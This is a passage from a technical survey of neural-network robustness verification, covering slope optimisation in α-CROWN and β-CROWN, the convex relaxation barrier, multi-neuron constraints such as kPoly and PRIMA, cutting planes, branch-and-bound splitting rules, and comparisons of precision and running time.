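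This also avoids the exponential growth that made back-substitution with both lower bounds computationally impractical, because the search adjusts only one slope per neuron.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts verifiers based on linear programs and verifiers based on their duals in one framework. Xu and colleagues credit it with showing that the slopes correspond to dual variables. With the same pre-activation bounds, the best slopes can therefore give the same result as the linear program. The results can differ if l and u come from a more precise method, because the linear program then also enforces l ≤ z ≤ u at each neuron, but back-substitution does not.

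### Each property needs its own slopes

The multipliers p and q depend on the property, so the argument gives one slope per neuron for each property. To prove that an image of a 7 keeps its label, the verifier has to bound nine score differences, and each may need different slopes.

When optimising several properties together, Kern and colleagues minimise the sum of the violations. This can be a poor compromise if the properties share their slopes. In the three-property example, the sum of the bounds is largest at slope 1/2, where two of the three bounds are −1. Three separate searches would make all three bounds exact.

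### Improving the pre-activation bounds too

The duality argument takes the bounds l and u as given, but in later layers they depend on the slopes chosen in earlier ones. Computing each bound is itself a small verification problem, and a search over the slopes can tighten these bounds as well. Xu and colleagues point out that the search can then give a tighter result than a linear program that holds l and u fixed.

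A second layer added to the same example shows how. Let y = a − z/2, which equals |z|/2 and so ranges over [0, 1], and let b = ReLU(y). Since y is never negative, b = y and the minimum of y − b is 0. (Neurons that are always active, such as ReLU(z + 2), can carry z and y forward.)

With slope 0 for the first neuron, the verifier computes the interval [−1, 1] for y, so it treats the second neuron as unstable and bounds b above by (y + 1)/2. A linear program that uses this interval includes both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which together imply y ≥ 0. But it keeps the upper line for b that was computed from [−1, 1]. At y = 0 this line allows b = 1/2, so the linear program returns −1/2 as the lower bound on y − b.

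A joint search can move the first slope to 1/2 while it computes the interval for y. The interval shrinks to [0, 1], the second neuron becomes stable, and the bound on y − b is exactly 0. The linear program can't do the same by making l and u variables, because the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), multiplies the neuron's input, so the problem would no longer be linear. It could find l = 0 in a separate run, but a verifier would then have to solve two linear programs for every neuron that might be unstable.

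Xu and colleagues plot the same effect for a network. With heuristic slopes, back-substitution gives a much looser bound than a linear program built from the same pre-activation bounds. Searching for better slopes quickly produces a tighter bound than that linear program. A new linear program built from the improved pre-activation bounds gives a slightly tighter bound still, so the search hadn't found quite the best slopes for the final bound.

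The extra precision takes time, because every step of the search recomputes the bounds of the hidden neurons. According to Kern and colleagues, the run time of one such computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Memory can also become a problem if every hidden bound gets its own slopes. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the sixth layer has 1,000 bounds, and each can depend on 2,500 earlier slopes, so this layer alone could need 2.5 million slopes. Xu and colleagues run the search on a graphics processor, where they say it can still be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

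### How much the search helps

Xu and colleagues tested the search inside a complete verifier, which splits unstable neurons into cases and bounds each case separately. They used three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs and limited each problem to 3,600 seconds on one CPU core and one GPU. The baseline, BaBSR, bounds one case at a time with a linear program. Problems on the Base network are classed as easy, medium or hard by how long BaBSR took to solve them. The table gives average times in seconds.

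| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the verifier optimises the slopes. Optimising them made it about 49 times faster on the easy problems and 5 times faster on the hard ones. With fixed slopes, the verifier was slower than BaBSR even though it processed many cases in parallel, because the looser bounds left too many cases undecided. The time limit makes the difference between BaBSR and the full method look smaller than it is, because BaBSR ran out of time on 54% of the problems for the Deep network, compared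 with 1.6% for the full method.

When the verifier doesn't split the problem, the gains are smaller. Kern and colleagues counted how many of 100 MNIST images α-CROWN and their own tool, SLiR, could prove robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, before and after optimising the slopes. They ran 20 optimisation steps for each lower and upper output bound, on four processor cores.

| Activation function | α-CROWN, before → after | SLiR, before → after |
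|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 → 33 | 29 → 33 |
| Tanh | 10 → 20 | 16 → 21 |
| GELU | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| Swish | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
| LiSHT | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |
| Mish | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 |

The sigmoid and tanh networks have six layers of 500 neurons, and the others are convolutional. The search removed SLiR's initial advantage for sigmoid but not for Swish, LiSHT and Mish, because α-CROWN builds its bounds for these three functions from several simpler operations, and changing the slopes doesn't recover all the precision lost that way. On the CIFAR-10 networks, where pixels could change by only 1/255, neither tool gained more than three images for any activation function. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input intervals were narrower there, which leaves less room to vary the slopes.

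These gains took a lot of computing time. On the sigmoid network, the search raised α-CROWN's total time from 16 to 3,185 seconds and let it prove six more images. SLiR's total time rose from 205 to 4,966 seconds, and it proved four more.

For functions other than ReLU, the range of useful slopes also matters. SLiR computes a sound offset for any slope, but when Kern and colleagues let the slopes vary freely on one CIFAR-10 network, the bounds became much worse after the first step. They therefore restrict each slope to the range in which no other line is better everywhere. This range can be narrow, such as 0.057 to 0.125 for one LogLog neuron, and they recompute it at every step because the neuron's input interval changes. They use a smooth function to map any number into the range, which makes the search less sensitive to the step size than clipping would.

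### Choosing the domain and the splits

A verifier can also choose its abstract domain during the analysis. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) do this in *Optimization and Abstraction* with a tool called Charon. It first uses gradients to look for an input that the network misclassifies. If it finds none, it uses the input x* that came closest to being misclassified to choose between boxes and zonotopes, and to decide how many of them it may combine in a union. If the proof fails, Charon splits the input region in two and starts again on each half.

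In one example, a network computes the exclusive "or" of two inputs, and Charon has to prove that the output is "true" when both inputs lie in [0.3, 0.7]. Zonotopes are too imprecise to prove this for the whole square, so Charon cuts it at x₁ = 0.5. Zonotopes are then precise enough for the left half but not the right. Charon cuts the right half at x₂ = 0.42, and proves the lower part with boxes and the upper part with zonotopes.

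A learned rule makes these choices from four numbers: the distance from x* to the centre of the region, how close x* is to being misclassified, the size of the gradient at x* and the average width of the region. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule on only 12 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when each trial is slow, to minimise the total time. A property that Charon couldn't decide within 700 seconds counted as 1,400 seconds. A bad rule can waste time, but it can't make a proof unsound, because it only chooses among sound analyses and the parts always cover the whole region.

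Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 problems from seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, allowing 1,000 seconds of processor time for each. Charon solved 85% more problems than their reimplementation of AI2 with single zonotopes, and 60% more than AI2 with unions of up to 64 zonotopes. On the 585 problems without convolutional layers, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a verifier with a hand-written splitting rule.

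These figures don't isolate the benefit of the learned rule. Charon found counterexamples for 123 of the 585 problems, whereas ReluVal found none and AI2 can't look for them. On problems where the property was true, ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many problems as Charon, but it also uses a different abstract domain. Anderson and colleagues couldn't run ReluVal's splitting rule inside Charon, because their software doesn't support that domain. A cleaner test would be to run Charon once with its learned rule and once with a fixed one.

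### Replacing lines with curves

A linear relaxation cannot follow a curved activation function exactly, whatever its slope. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, instead approximate the function with a polynomial and choose its degree during the analysis. They represent sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can contain products and powers of noise terms. For example, (ε, ε²) describes a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. They add a new noise term to cover each polynomial's approximation error.

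The verifier starts with degree 1 in every layer. If the resulting enclosure doesn't prove the property, the verifier raises the degree in one layer and repeats the analysis. To pick the layer, it multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change at that neuron affects the output. This gives less weight to errors that barely affect the output. The verifier also keeps the tightest pre-activation bounds from all earlier rounds.

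Ladner and Althoff compared six ways of choosing what to refine on random sigmoid networks, ten at each of seven depths. On networks with at least eight layers, counting linear and activation layers separately, choosing by the product of error and sensitivity gave the smallest output enclosure in 46 of 50 cases. On the shallowest networks it did so in only one of ten, while a random choice did so in five, with ties counted for each method. Refining a whole layer usually worked better than refining selected neurons. The highest degree in a layer determines how many terms the set needs, so raising the other neurons to that degree adds no terms.

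They also took ten MNIST images that the method could prove robust with degree 1 on a network with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. They increased the perturbation until degree 1 failed, and refinement still succeeded, in 48 seconds on average. The new limits they report for six of the images range from 0.0125 to 0.0257, up from 0.012. Because they selected the images this way, the test doesn't show how often refinement would help on other images.

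In another test, a network steers a small drone, and the verifier has to prove that the drone settles at its target height within five seconds. Errors build up because the verifier has to analyse the network again at every control step. With degree 1, the enclosure became too large after a few steps. Raising the degree in the first activation layer was enough to prove the property, and the proof took 296 seconds. POLAR, the only other tool Ladner and Althoff knew of that could prove it, took 1,533 seconds.

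The enclosure provably converges to the exact output set as the degrees increase, if the error tolerance shrinks to zero and the number of terms is unlimited. A search over slopes has no such guarantee. In practice, the number of terms grows so fast that the verifier has to merge some of them, which can eventually make the enclosure larger again.

### Tunable and automatically generated transformers

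Slope optimisation requires someone to first find a family of enclosures that are all sound. For ReLU this takes one line of algebra, but other functions need more work. Kern and colleagues compare the code for the activation functions that α-CROWN and SLiR both support. They count 1,340 lines in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR, which derives the offsets automatically.

Analysers for ordinary programs have the same problem. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) points out that existing transformers for domains such as octagons and polyhedra return one fixed output, although infinitely many sound outputs may exist. It proposes transformers that an analyser can tune with gradients, for precision or for speed.

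*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) moves the choice back to the design stage and uses a large language model to guide the search for new transformers. A generated transformer must meet the same soundness condition as a hand-written one, and a separate proof must show that it does before a verifier can rely on it.

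## What is gained by keeping several constraints or splitting into cases?

A verifier cannot prove some true specifications using a single lower line for each neuron, however well it chooses the lines. For these specifications, it can instead keep several constraints at once, including constraints that link neurons, or split the problem into cases and enclose each case separately.

### The triangle relaxation

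*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle, keeping both lower bounds, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, as well as the upper line. These inequalities, the equations for the weighted sums and the limits on the inputs form a linear program over the values of all neurons. If no solution violates the specification, the specification holds.

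The program can also be used to tighten the bounds l and u that define its triangles. Ehlers's tool, Planet, starts with bounds from interval arithmetic. It adds the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn. Narrower intervals give smaller triangles, so Planet rebuilds the program and repeats the process until the bounds barely change. The new bounds may fail for some allowed inputs, but they hold for every possible counterexample, which is all the proof requires.

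Planet also handles max-pooling neurons, which return the largest of their inputs. Ehlers calls his linear constraints for them the tightest possible, but Salman and colleagues point out that tighter ones exist. For d = max(x, y) with x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 2], his constraints allow d = 2 at x = y = 1. The inequality d ≤ 1 + y/2 is also sound and limits d to 1.5 at that point.

### What the single-neuron barrier leaves unproved

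The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of one ReLU. With the pre-activation bounds fixed, enclosing each activation function in its own smallest convex set gives a convex program with some bound B. Salman and colleagues show that no verifier that encloses the functions separately in convex sets can give a tighter bound than B. The dual of the relaxed program also gives exactly B, and so does the Lagrangian dual of the original non-convex problem, although it looks as if it could be tighter.

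The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping groups, so it limits DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. It also limits slope optimisation if the pre-activation bounds come from relaxations of the same kind.

Salman and colleagues measured the loss in practice by computing B for real ReLU networks. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, then one more for each wrong class. They estimate that this would take a single processor about 11 days for ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons. Their experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

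One experiment bounds the robust error, the share of MNIST test images for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. Proofs lower the upper bound and counterexamples raise the lower bound. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had one hour per problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so it gives only a range for them. The greedy method is a fast verifier that chooses its lines by a fixed rule.

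| Training and perturbation size | Error found by attack | Exact solver | Upper bound from optimal linear programs | Upper bound from greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For provable robustness, 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

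For the network trained on adversarial examples, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, but the optimal linear programs can't prove that it is below 61.6%. At least 27 percentage points of that bound therefore come from the relaxation, not from a weak attack. The gap almost disappears for networks trained to be provably robust, although the network in the last row misclassifies 39% of images even without perturbation.

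A second experiment searched for the largest perturbation size that each method could prove safe, using ten images per dataset. On a small convolutional MNIST network with normal training, the average was 0.0150 for the greedy method and 0.0189 for the optimal linear programs, while an attack first succeeded at 0.0527. Across the MNIST networks that were not trained for provable robustness, the size at which the attack first succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest size proved safe. The true limit lies between the two, so part of this gap may be due to the attack missing smaller perturbations that would succeed.

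### Two neurons and one joint constraint

Salman and colleagues name one source of the loss: the relaxation treats each neuron's input interval separately and ignores how neurons in the same layer vary together. The two ReLUs from the DeepPoly example are enough to show the effect. Let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. If both neurons are active, a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, it is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2.

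Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], and the triangles have the same upper lines as DeepPoly's enclosures, so the linear program also returns 3. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it allows both outputs to be 1.5, although both actually equal 1.

The triangle for the first neuron allows a₁ = 1.5 at z₁ = 1 because this point lies on the line between the neuron's outputs at z₁ = −2 and z₁ = 2, three quarters of the way along. z₁ reaches −2 only at the input (−1, −1) and 2 only at (1, 1). The point three quarters of the way between these inputs is (0.5, 0.5), where z₂ is 0, not 1. But each triangle constrains only its own neuron, so the program still allows a₁ = 1.5 when z₁ and z₂ are both 1.

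Adding the joint constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 closes the gap. An even stronger constraint is sound:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds when both neurons are active because 2x₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, when only one is active because x₂ and −x₂ are at most 1, and when neither is active because −x₁ is at most 1. Together with the four lower bounds a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂, it exactly describes the convex hull of all combinations of inputs and outputs that can occur. These five inequalities therefore give the exact maximum of every linear function of x₁, x₂, a₁ and a₂, whereas the two triangles use six inequalities and are still loose.

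### How kPoly and PRIMA find joint constraints

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019) introduced kPoly, which finds such constraints automatically. For a group of k ReLUs in one layer, it works as follows.

1. It bounds combinations of the pre-activations as well as each one separately. In the example, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so (z₁, z₂) lies in a diamond.
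2. It cuts this region by the signs of the pre-activations into at most 2ᵏ pieces. On each piece, every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces, in a space with k dimensions for the pre-activations and k for the outputs. The faces of the hull are the joint constraints.
4. It adds them to the linear program for the whole network.

Without the combined bounds from step 1, the method would gain nothing. The separate intervals allow z₁ = z₂ = 2, where a₁ + a₂ = 4, and the hull over the resulting square gives the same constraints as the two triangles taken separately.

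The computation needed for an exact convex hull grows quickly with dimension, so kPoly works with small groups, typically of three neurons. PRIMA, a successor from 2022, computes an enclosure of the hull, which is looser but still sound. This takes less time, so PRIMA can consider more overlapping groups. It also handles sigmoid and tanh. For some pairs of ReLUs, formulas can replace the general computation. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) describes the hull exactly for certain pairs whose shared inputs affect both neurons through a single weighted sum.

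The number of possible groups also grows fast. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Each triple has up to eight sign patterns and can contribute many constraints, and every constraint the verifier keeps is added to the linear program.

### Joint constraints for a few selected neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, build joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They add their method to the verifier Marabou, which runs it once, before splitting the problem into cases.

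DeepPoly first computes bounds for all neurons. The method then scores each unstable neuron by estimating how wide the output's range remains when the output's linear bounds depend on that neuron. It picks the layer with the highest total score and the k highest-scoring neurons in that layer. This is much like choosing a neuron to split, and Shmuel and Katz adapted the score from a splitting rule.

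For the selected neurons, the method looks for constraints such as

(a₁ − z₁) + (a₂ − z₂) ≤ t,

where each bracket may have the coefficient 1, −1 or 0 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. This gives 3ᵏ − 2k − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the method computes a sound t for every sign pattern of the selected neurons and keeps the largest, which is valid in all cases. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds of the other neurons, and the method repeats the whole process up to ten times.

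In a small example network, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise this bound to 0.1, which proves that the output is never negative. Constraining every pair of unstable neurons within a layer uses twelve constraints and gives the same bound.

Shmuel and Katz tested 344 robustness problems on MNIST networks, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds each. They compared Marabou with DeepPoly alone, with their partial method, and with a version that builds joint constraints for nearly all neurons. Each cell gives the number of problems solved and the average time per solved problem. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of returning 0.

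| Network | Problems | DeepPoly alone | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
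| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

The partial method solved 301 problems, compared with 202 for DeepPoly alone and 94 for the full version. But 65 of the 99 additional problems it solved over DeepPoly alone come from a single network, 8 × 100. The average times are hard to compare because each covers a different set of problems. For the 14 × 28 network, the three additional problems alone could explain the increase in average time from 16 to 1,321 seconds. On easy problems, DeepPoly alone was usually faster because it doesn't spend time building the constraints.

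On the network with softmax, the full version solved all 36 problems and the partial method solved 29, so selecting neurons can lose useful constraints. Shmuel and Katz built the full version themselves from the same components as their method, so these results don't measure kPoly or PRIMA directly.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but the current solution of the relaxed problem violates. A verifier can solve the relaxed problem, search for a cutting plane, add it and solve again, so it doesn't have to list all possible constraints in advance.

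*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses this idea to get past the barrier without joint constraints. It still encloses one ReLU at a time, but it considers the separate inputs of the neuron and not only their weighted sum z. In the two-neuron example, a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) satisfies

a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,

because neither input exceeds 1 or falls below −1. The upper side of the triangle, a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is merely the average of these two inequalities. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

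The solution with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both outputs at 1.5 violates a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these two cuts gives the exact bound a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. Joint constraints can still be stronger. The true maximum of a₁ + a₂ − x₁ is 1, which the joint constraint proves directly. The triangle constraints only give an upper bound of 2, with or without the cuts.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such cuts, so the method relies on a fast routine that finds violated ones. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that even the method's fast version, which propagates bounds instead of solving a linear program, outperforms the strongest verifier that the barrier allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to enclosures of the activation function itself. Salman and colleagues had already listed treating a ReLU and its weighted sum together as a possible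 way past the barrier. Later verifiers also take cuts from general integer-programming solvers, and those cuts can link neurons in different layers.

### Splitting on the signs of neurons

A verifier can split the problem on the sign of an unstable neuron's pre-activation z instead of adding constraints to one enclosure. The neuron's output a is exactly z when z ≥ 0 and exactly 0 when z ≤ 0, so neither case needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron. If the bound for a case proves the specification, that case is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits it again on another neuron. This method is called branch and bound, and the specification holds if the verifier proves it in every case.

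One split isn't enough for the two neurons from before.

| Case | Largest a₁ + a₂ that the relaxation allows | Reached at (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | (1, 0) |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | (1, 0) |

After the split on z₁, a₁ is exact, but at (1, 1) the second neuron's triangle still allows a₂ = 1, although its true value is 0. A second split, needed only when z₁ ≥ 0, lowers the bound to 2.

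With enough splits on the signs of ReLU inputs, a verifier for ReLU networks becomes complete. Once every sign is fixed, the linear program is exact, as Ehlers observes. There are finitely many sign patterns, so in exact arithmetic the search ends with a proof or a counterexample. A sigmoid is not linear on any interval, so splitting its input interval reduces the error, but no finite number of splits removes it.

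Completeness depends on using the split constraints as well as replacing the ReLUs. Suppose both neurons in the example are inactive. Then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, so x₁ can't exceed 0. Ordinary back-substitution would still give an upper bound of 1 for x₁, because it optimises over the whole input box.

β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, solves this problem with multipliers. In the case z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, any numbers β₁, β₂ ≥ 0 give

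x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂,

because the added terms can't be negative. The verifier can maximise the right-hand side over the whole box and still get a sound bound for this case. With β₁ = β₂ = 1/2, the right-hand side is x₁ − x₁ = 0, which is exact. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers by gradient steps, much like the search for slopes, and graphics processors can do this for many cases at once. The combined tool, α-β-CROWN, optimises slopes and multipliers together.

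Planet uses a linear program for each case and a satisfiability solver to organise the search. If a choice of signs has no solution, Planet looks for a small subset of the signs that causes the contradiction. It records this subset as a logical clause, so the search never tries it again. It also propagates bounds to find signs that follow from earlier choices. Ehlers reports that on 500 problems about collisions between vehicles, two general-purpose solvers, Yices and Gurobi, were too slow for practical use until he added the triangle constraints to their input. With these constraints, Gurobi was faster than Planet on most problems.

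On an MNIST network with 48 max-pooling neurons and 18 ReLUs, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that pixel changes of up to 8% could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12% it had no answer after four hours. Each max-pooling neuron has 16 inputs and so 16 possible cases, which makes 16⁴⁸ · 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations in total. (Ehlers prints 2¹⁶².)

### Adding constraints or multiplying cases

Suppose a network consists of 20 copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own pair of inputs. The sum of all 40 outputs has a true maximum of 40, but the triangles give a bound of 60. Proving the bound of 2 for one pair takes three cases. Until a pair has been split far enough, it can contribute 3 instead of 2, and there are always cases in which the other pairs contribute their full 2, so the total exceeds 40. A verifier that uses only triangles and splits on signs therefore needs at least 3²⁰ cases,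 or about 3.5 billion, to prove the bound of 40. With one joint constraint per pair, 20 constraints prove the same bound without any splits.

Keeping several constraints and splitting into cases correspond to the conjunctive and disjunctive completions that Cousot and Cousot described. A joint constraint or a cut adds another description of the same values, and the verifier keeps the intersection. A split replaces one description with several whose union covers the values. The ordinary triangle is also a conjunction, since it keeps both the enclosure with slope 0 and the one with slope 1.

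No conjunction of linear constraints can be tighter than the convex hull. For a ReLU with z in [−1, 1], the hull contains the point z = 0, a = 0.5, which no input produces. Every linear constraint that is sound for the ReLU also allows this point, and it may cause a false alarm in a later layer. Splitting on the sign of z removes the point.

Joint constraints also rely on small case splits. kPoly and the partial method both split the inputs to a group of neurons by sign pattern, then merge the results into constraints that hold for all patterns. The number of cases therefore grows only with the size of the group, but merging readmits points between the pieces that the split had excluded.

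### Choosing the neuron to split

The number of cases also depends on the order of the splits. BaBSR, the rule used by the linear-programming baseline in Xu and colleagues' experiments, uses available bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB, which takes more computation, tries out promising splits before choosing one.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the failed proof to choose where to split. If the linear lower bound from back-substitution isn't positive on the whole perturbation set, the input x* where it is smallest is a candidate counterexample. The verifier then runs the real network on x*. A wrong output shows that the specification is false, while a correct one shows that the relaxation was too loose at x*.

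The rule then measures how far each neuron's upper line lies above its ReLU at x*, and multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. Suppose one neuron has the interval [−2, 18] and another [−4, 4], with coefficients of equal size. If their inputs at x* are 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2. The rule therefore splits the second neuron, although a rule based on interval width would split the first.

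Neurons with a positive coefficient get a score of 0, because α-β-CROWN can already adjust the slopes of their lower lines. Only a split or better bounds can improve an upper line.

Li and colleagues built their rule into α-β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives the average number of splits and the average time.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
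| CIFAR-10, Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The new rule was faster on average than BaBSR on two of the four networks and faster than FSB on one. A few hard problems dominate these averages. On the Wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems, but it needed very many splits on some of the rest. Its median time there was 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.4 for BaBSR. On the MNIST network, most problems needed no split at all, so the choice of rule hardly mattered.

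Ignoring the lower lines' errors greatly reduced the number of splits. On the Base network, the rule needed an average of 578 splits on the problems that both it and a variant counting those errors solved, while the variant needed 43,855. This fits the explanation that the slope search already reduces those errors, so splitting to remove them wastes effort. Replacing the backward pass's coefficients with the real network's gradient had an even larger effect, raising the average on the Deep network from 8 splits to about 311,000.

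## How do precision and running time compare in experiments?

Keeping more constraints and splitting into more cases both take more computing time. Whether the added precision is worth the extra time depends on the network, the size of the perturbations and the time limit.

### What each method stores

The table compares how much computation each method needs for a fully connected network with L hidden layers of n neurons and about n inputs, in the worst case where nearly all neurons are unstable. It includes semidefinite programs, which also constrain products of neuron values.

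| Method | What it stores | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Two numbers per neuron | n²L |
| Zonotope | For each neuron in the current layer, a centre and one coefficient per noise term | n³L² |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | Two linear bounds and an interval per neuron | n³L² |
| Linear program with triangles | Each neuron's value as a variable, with three inequalities per unstable neuron | Polynomial for one program, but tightening all hidden bounds takes up to 2nL programs |
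| Joint constraints | The same program, with extra inequalities for each group of k neurons | Up to 2ᵏ sign patterns per group, and about nᵏ/k! possible groups per layer |
| Semidefinite program | A matrix with an entry for every pair of values, about n²L² in total | n³L³ for each step of the solver |

Lemesle and colleagues note that boxes take only about two operations for each operation of the network. A zonotope can have about kn noise terms by layer k, so multiplying it by the next weight matrix takes about kn³ operations. The total over all layers grows as n³L². DeepPoly has the same growth because it traces the n neurons of layer k back through k layers, at about n³ operations per layer. The figure for semidefinite programs follows from Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), who state in *(DNN)²* that the time for one solver step grows as the cube of the matrix's dimension.

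In the last hidden layer of an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, a box consists of 1,000 numbers and a zonotope consists of up to 1.9 million. The matrix of a semidefinite program for the whole network has 14.3 million entries.

### Three measures of precision

The most common measure is the share of properties that a verifier proves. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on which properties the researchers choose. In the earlier two-neuron example, a₁ + a₂ has a true maximum of 2. The triangles give an upper bound of 3, a semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41, and one joint constraint gives exactly 2. All three can prove that the sum stays below 3.5, but only the last two can prove that it stays below 2.5, and only the joint constraint can prove that it stays below 2.2. A test would show no difference between the methods if it included only properties that all of them can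 prove or that none of them can.

The width of the output bounds also shows differences between methods that prove the same properties. But widths aren't comparable across networks, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every output interval ten times wider without changing any prediction.

The most informative measure of precision is the gap between the computed bound and the exact optimum. In this example, the gap is 1 for the triangles and 0.41 for the semidefinite relaxation. Researchers can compute the exact optimum with a mixed-integer program, in which whole-number variables record which neurons are active. This can take exponential time, so they mostly do it for small networks. For larger networks, they count the images for which an attack finds no counterexample, which gives an upper limit on the number that can be verified.

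### AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly in 2019

In the paper that introduced DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues first compared it with AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. They ran all four on a single thread at six perturbation sizes from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most, while AI2 was the slowest and proved the least.

They then compared parallel versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly on larger networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images.

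| Network (hidden neurons) | Largest pixel change | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (1,810) | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly up to 4 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected (4,106) | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly up to 2.5 times faster |
| MNIST, sigmoid (3,010) | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | At most 35 s for DeepZ, 15 s for DeepPoly |
| MNIST, tanh (3,010) | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | At most 35 s for DeepZ, 15 s for DeepPoly |
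| CIFAR-10, fully connected (7,178) | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | DeepPoly up to 4.5 times faster |
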